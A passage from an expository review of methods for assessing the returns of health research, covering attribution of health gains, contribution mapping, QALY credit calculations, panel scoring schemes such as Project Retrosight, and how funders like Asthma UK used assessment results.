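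The large share of British papers matters because economists use guideline references to decide how much of a health gain to credit to a country's research. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* (Glover, Buxton and colleagues, 2014) used this approach for cancer. According to Gomes and Stavropoulou, the treatments in that study produced a net benefit worth £124 billion between 1991 and 2010, and the study credited 17% of it, about £21 billion, to UK research.

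However, *The impact of cancer research* (Lewison and Sullivan, 2008) found that British cancer guidelines cited British papers nearly three times as often as the country's share of cancer research would predict. If panels cite British work partly because they know it better, 17% is too high. A share of 10% would reduce the credit to about £12 billion. But British studies may be more relevant to British patients and hospitals. Grant and colleagues thought biased selection unlikely in their own sample, because an official appraisal had checked how each panel chose its evidence.

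The two methods work better together. An assessor can trace forward from a project to find the decisions that used it, then trace backward from each important decision to see what else it relied on. Doing both takes more work, but the assessor need only do so for the few decisions that matter most to the assessment.

### Contribution mapping

Kok and Schuit (2012), in *Contribution mapping*, doubt that anyone can realistically attribute a change in health to a single project. People who use research combine it with other knowledge and often cannot say where an idea came from. Their example is Edward Jenner's study of cowpox vaccination in the late 18th century. They think any trail from it to the eradication of smallpox in 1977 would be impossible to trace, and that it would be wrong to name Jenner's study as the source. Tracing the trail also would not show what Jenner could have done to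 make his results more useful.

Their method asks what people did with the research and how it helped them, without trying to calculate its share of the result. The assessor divides a project's history into three phases:

- Formulation lasts until the researchers learn that they have funding.
- Production lasts until they have established their findings.
- Extension is the period in which the findings spread and people use them.

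For each phase, the assessor records who did the research and whom they dealt with, such as officials who commented on the proposal. The assessor then picks out the people best placed to act on the findings, whom Kok and Schuit call potential key users. These people describe in their own words whether and how they used the research, before the assessor tells them what others have said about it and asks for their view. The assessor checks each claim against further interviews and documents, and everyone involved can comment on the draft. If accounts still conflict, the assessor reports the different versions.

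The resulting map covers new skills and working practices among the people involved, publications and other products, and use of the findings by people in contact with the project. It also includes any signs of use by strangers, but these are hard to find and verify. Kok and Schuit accept that the final effect on patients usually can't be determined. The method therefore avoids the hardest part of attribution, but it doesn't produce the figure that many funders want.

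### The 30 Ghanaian-Dutch studies

In *Which health research gets used and why*, Kok, Gyapong and colleagues (2016) applied the method to the Ghanaian-Dutch programme that Hanney called exceptional. The programme funded 79 small projects, and the team examined the first 30 to finish, interviewing 113 people. Each of the 30 had a Ghanaian leader and a budget of $10,000 to $20,000, excluding the investigators' salaries.

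The team counted a study as used if someone described a meaningful role for its findings in action for health, another person or a document supported the account, and the assessor found it plausible. They looked for uses 6 to 12 months after each study ended. By this test, people had used 20 of the 30 studies, including 17 of the 18 that potential users had initiated but only 3 of the other 12.

The head of a regional tuberculosis programme, for example, studied why patients stopped their treatment and found that the main reasons were money and distance. He then opened five new treatment sites in a district where there had been one, and arranged transport money and a daily meal for patients during the intensive phase. The research almost certainly influenced him, since he both did it and made the decisions. But he had worried about the problem for a long time and might have opened some of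 the sites anyway. Contribution mapping can record his account without settling whether he would have.

The figure of 17 out of 18 therefore measures use, and gives little indication of how many decisions would have been different without the research. It also covers a wide range of actions, from changes to national health insurance to local training for midwives. The comparison with the other 12 studies is striking, but nobody assigned studies to users at random. Officials can choose questions they already have the power to act on. This may be an excellent way to get research used, but it makes it hard to separate the effect of the research from that of the official's position.

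The results may also overstate the importance of interaction with the investigators, because unknown readers are difficult to find, as Kok and colleagues acknowledge. Only one study had an identified use that involved no such interaction, and that use came more than two years after the study ended.

Two of the studies on health insurance had very different effects on policy. One involved no potential users of the research, but it finished just as the government was designing a national scheme and considering what role districts should play, and several of its recommendations entered the policy. The other, led by a district health director who wanted to influence the scheme, recommended insurance based in communities. The national task force disregarded it because it did not fit the plans. Research that agrees with the direction of policy is easier to use, but for the same reason it may have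 changed policy less.

### Calculating the credited health gain

An assessor who still wants a figure for health can multiply three numbers:

Credited health gain = benefit per patient × additional patients treated × share credited to the research

In this invented example, a trial shows that a treatment gives each patient an extra 0.04 QALYs, and 5,000 more patients a year then receive it. The total gain is 200 QALYs a year, or 2,000 over ten years. The guideline that recommends the treatment relies on four trials, including this one. A rival trial would have led to the same recommendation one year later.

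| How the assessor assigns credit | QALYs credited over ten years | Value at £20,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| All of it to this trial | 2,000 | £40 million |
| Equal shares to the four trials | 500 | £10 million |
| Only the year gained by having this trial | 200 | £4 million |

The values leave out the cost of the treatment, which the assessor would have to subtract to get the net benefit. The choice of method changes the answer tenfold, even when the estimates of how well the treatment works and how many people receive it stay the same.

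Equal shares and counterfactual credit measure different things. Equal shares add up to 100%, so four funders cannot each claim the whole benefit. Counterfactual credit need not add up to 100%. If any three of the four trials would have persuaded the panel, removing one would have made no difference, so each gets no credit. If the panel needed all four, each gets full credit and the total is 400%. An assessor should say which method they used, especially if the funder plans to add up the results of several projects.

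In published estimates, the share of health gains credited to research is often an assumption. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe a 2008 analysis by the consultancy Access Economics that credited half of Australia's health gains to research worldwide and 3.04% of that half to Australian research, or about 1.5% of the total gain. A later analysis by the same consultancy, by then part of Deloitte, assumed similar shares, 50% and 3.14%, then credited 35% of the Australian portion to one national funder, or about 0.55% of the total. Lowering the share credited to research worldwide from half to a quarter would halve all the credited benefits.

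### Potential and realised benefit

The best-known economic figure for the English Health Technology Assessment programme comes from Guthrie, Hafner and colleagues (2016), in *Returns on Research Funded Under the NIHR Health Technology Assessment (HTA) Programme*. They identified 27 candidate studies likely to have large benefits. They kept the ten that measured health in QALYs and found a new treatment more than 60% likely to be cost-saving or cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY.

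The team then calculated what the NHS would gain if it fully adopted all ten findings for one year. If a QALY is valued at £20,000, the net benefit would be £3.0 billion. The whole programme cost about £367 million from 1993 to 2012, including NHS support for the research, so 12% of that potential benefit would cover the cost. If a QALY is valued at £30,000, the benefit rises to £5.0 billion and the share needed to cover the cost falls to about 7%.

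Choosing promising studies was reasonable for this purpose, because if ten studies can pay for the whole programme, the other 733 don't need to contribute anything, as long as they do no net harm. But the £3.0 billion is a potential benefit, and the calculation does not show that patients received any of it. RAND Europe's *Analysing the economic impact of the Health Technology Assessment programme*, a brief on the same work, explains that the team assumed 100% adoption and credited the whole benefit to the programme's research.

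The programme would have covered its cost only if enough of the potential benefit occurred and was due to its research. Suppose the benefit is proportional to the number of patients treated. If 40% of eligible patients received the new treatments and the research deserved 30% of the credit, the benefit due to the research would be 12% of the potential, just enough to cover the programme's cost. If only 20% received them, it would be 6%, or half the cost.

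Some of the other assumptions make the estimate cautious. Hospitals would probably use a successful treatment for longer than a year, and the calculation leaves out savings from research that shows an existing treatment to be useless. Other assumptions are generous. Patients in ordinary care might benefit less than those in the studies, and the team assumed that the NHS budget would grow to pay for the new treatments. With a fixed budget, the NHS would have to give up other care, and the health lost would reduce the gain.

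Guthrie and colleagues also prepared ten case studies of what had actually happened. Three projects had clearly changed practice. In three more there was some evidence of change, but it was harder to link to the project. These cases cannot show whether the programme reached 12%, because only four of them were among the ten studies in the calculation and the team had chosen them for their high potential. But they show why full adoption is unlikely. Some of the research found that doctors should stop using a treatment, but doctors may trust their own experience of it, and patients or manufacturers may press them to continue.

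An American study of 28 large trials funded by the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke used data on actual uptake instead of assuming full adoption. Hanney and colleagues report that six of the trials led to better health, with a total gain of 470,000 QALYs in ten years. The necessary data were available for only eight trials, which shows how much harder it is to measure realised benefit. The study still gave the research all the credit, because it assumed that the trials had caused every change in the use of the treatments.

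## Scoring and comparing cases

Case studies show a funder what each project led to, but they are hard to compare. If one describes a new guideline and another describes a research group that trained five doctors, a reader can't tell which project did more. Assessors therefore often score each case study, usually with one number for each payback category. They can then average the scores for each type of research, check whether projects that do well in one category also do well in another, and look for features that successful projects share.

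The scores leave out how the effects came about. Wooding and colleagues found that the evaluation of Heartstart Scotland had effects by at least five routes. Senior ambulance staff took part in the research, and its data informed the management of the scheme. A leading resuscitation specialist quoted the findings when he argued for defibrillators elsewhere. Guidelines cited the papers, and the project later supplied a third of the patients in a review of 37 papers. A funder could not learn from a high policy score which of these routes to encourage in other projects.

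Buxton and colleagues warned in their 1999 advice to the Department of Health that descriptions of projects may be hard to compare because the projects themselves differ, and that scoring them can hide this. They also warned that reviewers' scores are hard to validate and do not transfer from one assessment to another.

### Scoring survey answers in North Thames

An early attempt at scoring came from the North Thames region of the NHS, which funded a wide range of research. *Assessing Benefits from Department of Health and National Health Service Research* (Buxton, Hanney and colleagues, 2000) describes the evaluation. The Brunel group sent questionnaires to 164 principal investigators and received 115 replies (70%). Hanney and colleagues' 2017 review reports that 41% of the projects had an impact on policy, 43% changed what practitioners or managers did, and 37% benefited health or the health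 service.

These percentages count a small change in one clinic and a new national policy equally, so the assessors scored each reported impact on how important the research was to the change and the level at which the change was made. For example, a trial that led a single hospital to rewrite its procedures would score high for importance and low for level, while a trial that was one of 50 references in a national guideline would do the reverse.

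The group then carried out 19 case studies (18 by another published count) and used the fuller information to score those projects again. The new scores often differed somewhat from the old ones, but not all in the same direction. The questionnaires had not systematically missed payback, and the researchers had not, in general, greatly exaggerated it. Hanney, Davies and Buxton (1999), in *Assessing benefits from health research projects*, concluded that questionnaires were a reasonably robust way to monitor research routinely, although the case studies had exposed weaknesses that needed fixing.

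That conclusion is fair for a whole programme, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out in an average. It is less reassuring for a funder comparing two particular projects. If case studies would have raised one project's score by two points and lowered the other's by two, the survey would give the right average but might rank the two projects in the wrong order.

### Written scales in the Netherlands

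Oortwijn, Hanney and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the impact of health technology assessment in the Netherlands*, developed the same two criteria into detailed scales. They looked at 43 projects from the main Dutch programme for assessing treatments and received survey replies about 34. Only 26 of these had also produced a final report, so the team scored those. Ten experts, drawn from bodies such as patient organisations, health insurers and the health ministry, read a short summary of each project and gave it two scores from 0 to 10 in each of five categories. For policy, the points on the scales were roughly as follows:

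| Score | Nature of the policy | How much the project affected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Substantial policy of an international body or national government | At least one policy relied almost solely on the project |
| 8 | Policy or advice from a national body, such as the Health Council | Considerable impact |
| 6 | Policy of a national professional body | Moderate impact |
| 4 | Policy of a local unit of the health service | Some identifiable impact |
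| 2 | A claim without details, or an expected impact | A claim without details, or an expected impact |
| 0 | None | None |

The team multiplied the two policy scores, and did the same for changes in practice and for health benefits. A project that had some identifiable impact on an international policy therefore scores 10 × 4 = 40, as does a project that was almost the only basis for a local policy. A vague claim scores 2 × 2 = 4 out of 100. Adding the scores would have given it 4 out of 20, which is too generous for a claim nobody can check.

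Multiplying scores treats an 8 as worth twice as much as a 4, but the numbers only rank the descriptions they stand for. Nobody has shown that advice from a national body matters exactly twice as much as a local policy.

The team added the scores for publications and presentations, and likewise the scores on the two scales for benefits to later research, because these are separate achievements. The maximum was therefore 20 in these two categories and 100 in the other three, so a grand total would have been meaningless. Oortwijn and colleagues instead proposed plotting each project's five results on a spider chart, whose size and shape would represent the project's payback. This keeps the categories visible, but the size can mislead because the chart's area depends on the order of the categories around it.

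The experts agreed much more about publications than about impact on policy or practice. Only 2% of their scores for publications were three or more points from the median, compared with 19% for the degree of impact on policy and 19% for the degree of impact on practice. This is unsurprising, because anyone can count papers, but careful people differ about how far a guideline relied on a particular project.

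Nine experts then met to discuss the five projects with the most disagreement. Four experts changed some of their scores, usually downwards, because they had decided to disregard benefits that researchers expected but that had not yet occurred. The team also asked the experts to score five projects again after reading full case studies, which would have repeated the North Thames comparison. Only four to six experts replied for each case, so the team did not publish the results.

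Average scores were similar across most of the programme's funding rounds, except that a group of projects on PET scanning did worse on knowledge and on benefits to later research. One of these projects had stopped early and scored extremely low, but a difference remained without it. Oortwijn and colleagues warn that such small groups can easily differ by chance. They also think they assessed the programme too soon, and suggest waiting at least three to five years before asking about effects on policy.

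### Project Retrosight

The most ambitious use of scoring is Project Retrosight, the study of heart and stroke research in Australia, Canada and the UK. Wooding and colleagues wanted to know what distinguishes research that goes on to have a large effect, so they needed a wide range of projects and a way to rank them.

The team began with 1,347 project grants that the participating funders had awarded between 1989 and 1993. It sent the principal investigators a short web survey about the results and used the replies to make a first estimate of each project's payback. Within each country, it sorted the projects into eight groups by whether they were basic or clinical, large or small, and apparently high or low in payback, then picked one project at random from each group. The Canadian budget allowed four extra cases and the UK team added one, which made 12 Canadian, nine British and eight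 Australian cases.

The selection was not fully random. Only researchers who had answered the survey could be chosen. Of the first 28 selected, 22 agreed to take part, and three of their case studies were never completed, so about a third of the final 29 cases came from outside the original draw. If researchers with little to report were more likely to refuse, the cases in the low-payback group would show more payback than is typical of low-payback research.

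The assessors based each case study on interviews, documents and citation data. At least one outside expert reviewed each draft, and most drafts had two reviewers.

A panel of nine then rated the cases. It included independent experts and a member of the research team from each country. The panel received summaries, the citation analysis and the reviewers' comments, and could read the full case studies. It did not see the payback estimates from the original survey, so those could not influence the ratings.

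Each panel member gave every project five ratings, one for each payback category, on a scale from 0 to 9. Zero meant no payback, 1 meant the least payback among the 29 projects, and 9 meant the most. Their first ratings were already quite similar. The panel members then spent two days discussing the cases they disagreed on most, and everyone rated the projects again.

The workshop was meant to remove disagreements caused by misreading the evidence and keep those caused by different values. For example, discussion could correct the rating of a member who had overlooked a guideline, but members who knew about the guideline and disagreed about its importance could keep their different ratings. The team analysed the median of the nine ratings, so one unusually harsh or generous member would have had little effect.

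| Payback category | Projects with some payback, out of 29 | Average rating, basic research (15 projects) | Average rating, clinical research (14 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 29 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Research targeting and capacity building | 29 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Policy and product development | 23 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Health and health sector benefits | 19 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Broader economic benefits | 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

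Basic research did somewhat better in the first two categories, but clinical research did much better on policy and health. All 14 clinical projects had some wider impact, compared with nine of the 15 basic ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. A later assessment could find a smaller gap, because laboratory work takes longer to reach patients.

### Knowledge and wider impact

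The team also calculated correlations between the ratings in different categories. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, with both ratings rising together, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The correlation between policy and health was 0.79, so the panel usually judged that projects that had influenced policy had also benefited health. The correlation between knowledge and research capacity was lower, at 0.53.

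Knowledge scores had almost no correlation with scores in the other three categories (0.13 for policy, 0.12 for health and −0.05 for the economy), so the team separated academic impact from wider impact. The team got the same grouping using either the 29 medians or all 261 individual ratings in each category.

Twenty-nine cases are too few to support a claim of "no correlation". If we treat the medians as ordinary measurements, a correlation of 0.13 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.47, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Combining the two types of research may also hide a link, because basic projects scored higher on knowledge and lower on policy, which pulls the overall correlation down. Among clinical trials alone, those that added most to knowledge might still have had more influence on policy.

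But even if the correlation were 0.47, differences in knowledge ratings would account for less than a quarter of the variation in policy ratings. A funder that judged its influence on policy from its researchers' academic success would still often be wrong.

### Looking for the causes of success

Wooding and colleagues then divided the projects into high, middle and low impact and compared the two ends. For wider impact, three features stood out:

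| Feature | High-impact projects | Low-impact projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical researchers had involved practitioners or patients in planning the work or promoting its use | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Clinical researchers had thought through how the findings could reach practice | 5 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Basic researchers had a clear clinical motivation | 5 of 5 | 3 of 6 |

(The paper's text calls the last comparison group low in academic impact, apparently by mistake.)

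The pattern is plausible, but it rests on very few projects. Seven of the nine clinical projects in the first row had involved practitioners or patients. If their involvement made no difference to impact, there would still be a one in six chance that all five high-impact projects were among those seven. The chance is about one in 21 for the second row and about one in eight for the third.

Even one in 21 is not very strong evidence, because the team examined many possible factors, and a long enough list will usually produce a few coincidences. Some of the factors also came from looking for what the high-impact cases had in common. The coders knew that those projects had succeeded, which may have made them more likely to see foresight in an interview. Successful researchers may also wrongly remember having had a plan all along.

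The team acknowledged most of these limits and described its interpretation as cautious. It did not compare countries, because a different group had written each country's case studies and the scores might have reflected who wrote them. It also dropped its analysis of large and small grants, because the range of grant sizes was narrow and differed between countries, and the funders' records of grant size were not always correct.

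The study gives good evidence that these 29 projects had a wide range of effects, and reasonable evidence that clinical research has more impact beyond academia within 20 years. Its findings on engagement and planning are better treated as ideas to test on another set of projects.

### Scoring the evidence separately in Australia

A score for policy impact can be low because the effect was small or because the evidence for it was poor. *Does health intervention research have real world policy and practice impacts* (Cohen, Schroeder and colleagues, 2015) tried to distinguish the two. It covered Australian trials and evaluations of health programmes and treatments, excluding drugs and vaccines, that began between 2003 and 2007. The lead researchers of 50 of the 70 eligible studies completed two surveys and an interview.

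Two members of the team decided that 19 of the 50 (38%) had led to at least one real-world impact. A panel of 12 then heard a presentation on each of the 19 and scored it on a handheld keypad, from 1 to 9, on four questions:

- Did independent evidence confirm the impact?
- Was there a clear link between the research and the impact?
- How widely had the impact spread, given the people it could have reached?
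- How important was it?

Cohen and colleagues sensibly did not add the four scores together. One study averaged 6.0 for its link to the claimed impact but only 2.4 for importance. The panel was fairly confident that the research had caused the impact but thought the impact didn't matter much. A total would have made this study look the same as one with a doubtful link to an important impact.

The 38% rate depends on a broad definition of impact. Half of the 42 reported impacts were things like websites, manuals and training courses, which may help people change what they do but don't show that anyone has. Two of the 19 studies counted as having an impact had only impacts of this kind. If those two are counted as having no impact, the rate falls to 17 of 50, or 34%.

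The definition was stricter than the payback framework's in another respect. The team assigned inclusion in a professional guideline to the same lesser group as the manuals, whereas a payback assessor would count it as informing policy.

The panel agreed well about the studies with high and medium impact and less well about the weakest six, for which there was often little evidence. Part of that difference comes from how agreement was measured. The standard deviation of the scores was divided by their average, so the same spread looks larger when the average is low. A standard deviation of 1.5 points gives 0.2 if the average is 7.5 and 0.5 if it is 3. Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving a case unscored until somebody finds adequate evidence, which seems better than averaging 12 guesses.

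### How weights can reverse a ranking

A funder with five ratings for each project will often want a single ranking. Buxton and colleagues expected any way of combining different kinds of benefit to be subjective.

Suppose five people have rated a large set of projects from 0 to 9, and the funder wants to compare three of the projects: a laboratory study, a drug trial, and a test of a new home nursing service. The example uses only three categories to keep it short.

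| Project | Category | The five ratings | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study | Knowledge | 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 7–9 |
| | Policy | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 1–3 |
| | Health | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0–2 |
| Drug trial | Knowledge | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 4–6 |
| | Policy | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 4–6 |
| | Health | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 3–5 |
| Nursing study | Knowledge | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 1–3 |
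| | Policy | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6 | 5–7 |
| | Health | 2, 4, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 2–9 |

A research council might give knowledge 60% of the weight, and policy and health 20% each. The laboratory study's score is then 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.4. A health service might prefer 20% for knowledge and 40% each for policy and health.

| Project | Score with 60% on knowledge | Score with 20% on knowledge |
|---|---|---|
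| Laboratory study | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Drug trial | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Nursing study | 3.8 | 5.6 |

The order reverses, although the ratings and evidence are the same. Both sets of weights are defensible, because the two funders want different things from research. But a funder that chose its weights after seeing the ratings could put almost any case it favoured first.

The panel agrees about everything except the nursing study's effect on health, which members rated from 2 to 9. Two members may have seen no proof that patients benefited, while the other three accepted the researchers' account. If the right rating is 4 instead of 7, the nursing study's score under the health service's weights falls from 5.6 to 4.4, just below the drug trial. The funder would learn more from checking what happened to the patients than from debating the weights.

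Weighting all five payback categories equally is a choice, though it may look neutral, and it gives 60% of the total to the three kinds of wider impact. Ratings for policy and health also tend to be correlated, as they were in Project Retrosight, so a project that changes policy often gets credit twice for much the same success.

It is usually better to publish the category scores separately. If the funder needs a ranking, it should fix the weights before the panel meets, then rank the projects again with other weights. A project that comes first under every reasonable set of weights is a safe choice. If the order keeps changing, as it does here, the funder should report that the projects are good at different things.

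### Why scores do not carry over between studies

The top score in each of the three studies means something different:

| Study | Cases scored | Raters | What the top score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooding and colleagues | 29 | 9 | The most payback of any project in the set |
| Oortwijn and colleagues | 26 | 10 | A written description of the largest payback that could be expected |
| Cohen and colleagues | 19 | 12 | A written description, such as "extremely important" |

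Project Retrosight's ratings are relative to the other projects in the set. The project with the greatest health benefit gets a 9 whether it saved a hundred lives or a million. If the panel had added a more successful project, that one would have received the 9 and some of the others would have moved down. A 6 for a heart project therefore can't be compared with a 6 for an arthritis project from another study, even if both panels used the same scale.

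This also makes relative ratings useless for measuring progress. Suppose a funder has panels rate one set of projects in 2010 and another in 2020, and every project in the second set produced twice the health gain of its counterpart in the first. Each panel would give its best project a 9 and spread the others below it, so the average rating might not change.

Written descriptions only partly solve the problem. The Australian panel's fixed example of a 9 for importance was research on the vaccine against human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical cancer. None of the 19 studies had done anything comparable, yet some members gave an 8. Cohen and colleagues suspect that raters tend to give similarly high scores to everything above a certain level. They recommend clearer guidance for panels that want to compare their scores with other panels' scores.

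Percentages can be just as hard to compare. All 14 clinical projects in Project Retrosight had some wider impact, compared with 38% of the Australian studies, but the Retrosight projects had had 15 to 20 years to produce it, while nearly half of the Australian studies had finished within three years of the assessment. Cohen and colleagues also discuss an earlier assessment of health promotion research in New South Wales, in which 10 of 17 cases (59%) had a moderate or high impact. That assessment defined impact more broadly, and its lowest score was "limited", so no project could score zero. The 2017 review by Hanney and colleagues counts only 15 projects in the same assessment, which raises the figure to 67%.

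Comparing impact across cases remains an unsolved problem. Graham and Hanney (2026), in *Global Landscape of Research Impact Assessment*, list telling high impact from low impact "without shared standards" among the field's main challenges. The UK's national assessment of universities has scored more than 13,000 impact case studies in its last two rounds, but even it doesn't fully solve the problem. All 34 of its subject panels judge how significant an impact was and how far it reached, but they have some discretion in how they apply these criteria.

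Two funders that want to compare their results could ask both panels to rate the same five or six case studies along with their own. If one panel consistently scored the shared cases two points higher, the funders could adjust for the difference. They could also compare simple figures, such as the share of projects that a national guideline had cited within ten years, as long as both funders searched the same kinds of guideline.

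## Using the results to decide what to fund

Funders commission payback assessments partly to decide what to support next, but it is often hard to tell whether an assessment changed anything. Many funders report that the findings "informed" their strategy or will do so, which could mean that they reallocated funding or only that someone read the report. A specific decision is better evidence, especially if there is reason to think the funder would have decided differently without the assessment.

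### Asthma UK's second research centre

Asthma UK, a patient charity that was spending up to £3 million a year on research, asked the Brunel group in 2008 to assess all its types of funding. *Conducting retrospective impact analysis to inform a medical research charity's funding strategies* describes the work. The team surveyed 153 project leaders and ten former research fellows, and 96 of the 163 replied (59%). It also wrote 14 case studies: nine on projects, two on fellowships, two on professorial chairs that the charity had funded since 1988, and one on a research centre that it had funded jointly with the Medical Research Council since 2005.

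Few of the 90 projects in the survey had led to wider impact:

| Kind of benefit | Projects reporting it already | Projects expecting it later |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on policy | 13% | 17% |
| Product development | 17% | 31% |
| Health benefits of any kind | 10% | 31% |

Some of the successful projects had a clear use from the start. Richard Hubbard applied for money to study the safety of asthma medicines in pregnancy because the evidence behind existing guidelines was weak. He published his findings in late 2008, and the British guideline included them by June 2009.

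Asthma UK also wanted to know how much money its grants had attracted from other funders. Its £9.2 million of project grants had led to follow-on projects with almost £25 million from elsewhere, or about £2.70 for every pound. Because other work had often contributed to those later grants too, the team asked researchers whether the original project's contribution to each new grant was considerable, moderate or small, and counted 90%, 50% or 10% of the money accordingly. This reduced the total to £12.9 million, or £1.40 per pound. The percentages are the team's own estimates, but the adjusted figure is fairer than crediting Asthma UK with the full amount.

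Asthma UK concluded from the assessment that it was worth funding a mixture of projects, early-career researchers and senior research leaders, and giving small grants that help researchers win larger ones elsewhere. It also noticed that it had spent relatively little on research aimed directly at improving patients' quality of life. Its strategy for 2011–2016 included a second centre, for applied research, which would bring researchers together to run large clinical trials across the UK.

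The new centre fits the findings well, because the existing centre had impressed the assessors and the new one would address a gap they had identified. However, the account of how the charity used the report comes from Leanne Metcalf, a co-author who worked for the charity. She was well placed to know, but also had an interest in showing that the assessment was worthwhile.

The assessment is also weak evidence that a centre is a better investment than spending the same amount on projects. A professor with 20 years of support should have produced more than a team with a two-year grant, and the published results do not compare the impact per pound of each type of funding. According to the paper, it is also difficult to say how much of the chairs' impact was due to Asthma UK's money. The charity had good reason to think that a second centre could succeed, but weaker evidence that it was the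 best use of the money.

### Decisions and statements of intent

The clearest change in funding was in Northern Ireland. Its government did not contribute to the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which runs the Health Technology Assessment programme, so researchers there could not apply to NIHR programmes. In a 2012 assessment that drew on the payback framework, 84 of 169 principal investigators replied to a survey and described this exclusion as a major constraint. In a review of 36 programmes, Hanney and colleagues report that Northern Ireland decided to subscribe to the NIHR as a result of the assessment.

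The survey also found that 19% of projects had influenced policy, but that figure probably mattered less to the decision than the complaints about access. Asking researchers what is holding them back can make an assessment useful, even if the impact figures do not show what to change.

Hanney and colleagues mention three other funders that used their results:

| Funder | What followed, according to published accounts | What remains unclear |
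|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland's government | It decided to subscribe to the NIHR | Whether the researchers' complaints would have been enough without the assessment |
| Asthma UK | It planned a second research centre | Whether it would have planned one anyway |
| Catalonia's health research agency | The study informed its later actions | Which actions |
| National Breast Cancer Foundation, Australia | The charity said the findings were informing its funding strategy | Which grants it changed |

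The last two funders may have made important changes, but a reader cannot tell from these statements. A year or two after an assessment, a funder could publish a short list of the decisions that came from it, with the finding behind each and the amount of money involved.

### The English programme from 2003 to 2013

The Health Technology Assessment programme commissioned a further evaluation of the decade after its first survey. Guthrie, Bienkowska-Gibbs and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of the National Institute for Health Research Health Technology Assessment*, combined 20 interviews, a survey of 619 grant holders through Researchfish, an analysis of 1,087 publications, and 12 payback case studies. Other papers had cited the publications more than twice as often as expected for their field.

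The case studies show that the programme's research mainly reached patients through guidelines, as it had in the first decade. The programme's links with NICE and the National Screening Committee helped, but did not always work. Guthrie and colleagues therefore suggest that the programme work more closely with other organisations that write guidelines.

They also recommend waiting for a study's results before deciding how much to spend on disseminating them, instead of giving every project the same support. A trial that supports existing practice needs little publicity. But if a trial shows that a cheaper drug works as well as an expensive one, the cheaper drug's manufacturer may have little reason to promote the finding, and the expensive drug's manufacturer may oppose it. The programme could concentrate its dissemination money on cases like this.

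Another recommendation concerns the cost of introducing new treatments. Several case studies found that the programme's trials reported costs incompletely, often leaving out what a hospital would have to spend at the start. A treatment that saves money over ten years may still be hard to introduce if the hospital first has to train staff or reorganise a ward.

These suggestions are sensible, though many come from people close to the programme. Eight of the 20 interviewees had an internal perspective, and Guthrie and colleagues acknowledge that people who know a programme well are likely to support it. The evaluation also cannot show whether the programme followed the suggestions.

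The programme's growth also doesn't show that impact assessment brings in money. Its planned budget rose to £88 million by 2012–13, but the increase came from a 2006 national research strategy and later spending decisions, all of which came before this evaluation. To claim that an assessment led to an increase, a funder would need some record that the people who set the budget used the assessment.

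### Research councils in Canada and Britain

The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the country's national health research funder, adapted the framework in a 2006 paper. Raftery, Hanney and Greenhalgh (2016) report in *Models and applications for measuring the impact of health research* that the funder kept the five main categories, changed some of the details, and listed the information it might use for each category. They suggest that this adaptation was an important step towards the Canadian Academy of Health Sciences' 2009 version. The 2006 paper describes the method but not its results, so it is evidence that a national funder found the categories useful, but not that they changed what it funded.

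Klautzer and colleagues (2011) applied the framework outside health, to the Future of Work programme of Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. Social research is a harder test of the method because it often has no equivalent of a clinical guideline, where an assessor can look up the sources of a recommendation. The council's psychology awards had already shown how hard it can be to trace the use of a single grant.

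An assessment of the council's AIDS programme used a different framework but ran into similar difficulties. The assessors interviewed the researchers on all 14 completed projects, then followed their contacts to find people who had used the work. Half of the researchers said the programme had helped people outside universities solve problems or develop policies. Like the arthritis charity's assessors, they advised against ordinary sampling. A social science funder would therefore have to look at every project in some detail, which is expensive.

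### Which programmes report more impact

A funder may want to know how its programme compares with others and which kinds of research tend to have more impact. The review by Hanney and colleagues offers some help, although they had connections to the framework and to the English programme.

Programmes that assess treatments for a health service report the most influence on policy. In nine of them, the median share of projects that influenced policy was 77%, compared with 35% for all 31 programmes with a figure for policy. For most of their projects, a decision-maker had asked for a review of existing evidence. The Dutch programme had the lowest figure of the nine, 29%. Researchers proposed many of its topics, and most of its projects were clinical trials.

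A review can make a large difference when someone has requested it, as one did in Quebec. There, 55 of 118 hospitals had a policy of doing routine chest X-rays before surgery. Three years after the province's health technology council reported on the practice, all but three had dropped the policy, and 79% gave the report as a reason. The council's assessors concluded that the "best insurance for impact" was a request from somebody with a decision to make.

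Only four of the 22 other programmes with a figure for influence on policy reported it for more than half of their projects. In three of those four, the assessors gave some of the credit to users who had helped to choose the topics or worked with the researchers. Another four programmes reported influence for 10% of their projects or fewer, and three of these included basic research.

The pattern suggests that a funder who wants to influence policy should find a policy customer before commissioning the research. However, requested research does not necessarily do more good. A customer usually asks about a decision it already intends to make, so it is likely to use the answer whether the benefit is large or small. Laboratory research may take decades to reach patients but eventually lead to a new class of drugs.

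The percentages are also a poor basis for ranking, partly because "use" can mean different things. In Austria, officials used 67 of 69 reports in their decisions, but the decision fully matched the recommendation for only 45% of reports. At a Canadian hospital for women and children, 32% of researchers said their work had changed clinical practice, while 55% said it had informed practice by improving understanding or awareness. The review needed a single figure, so it used the average of the two, 43%.

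Programme size matters too, because the review gives every programme equal weight. An occupational therapy charity had results for eight projects, three of which had affected local practice, so one more success would have raised its rate from 37.5% to 50%. In the Hong Kong survey of 178 projects, one more success would have added about half a percentage point.

Fellowships are difficult to compare with projects because fellows may report what they achieved over a career. When Action Medical Research, a British charity, surveyed its past fellows, 30% reported an influence on guidelines, more than twice the 13% of Asthma UK's projects that had influenced policy. But much of the patient benefit the fellows reported came from later research. A funder who moved money from projects to fellowships because of these figures would be comparing several years of someone's work with a single grant.

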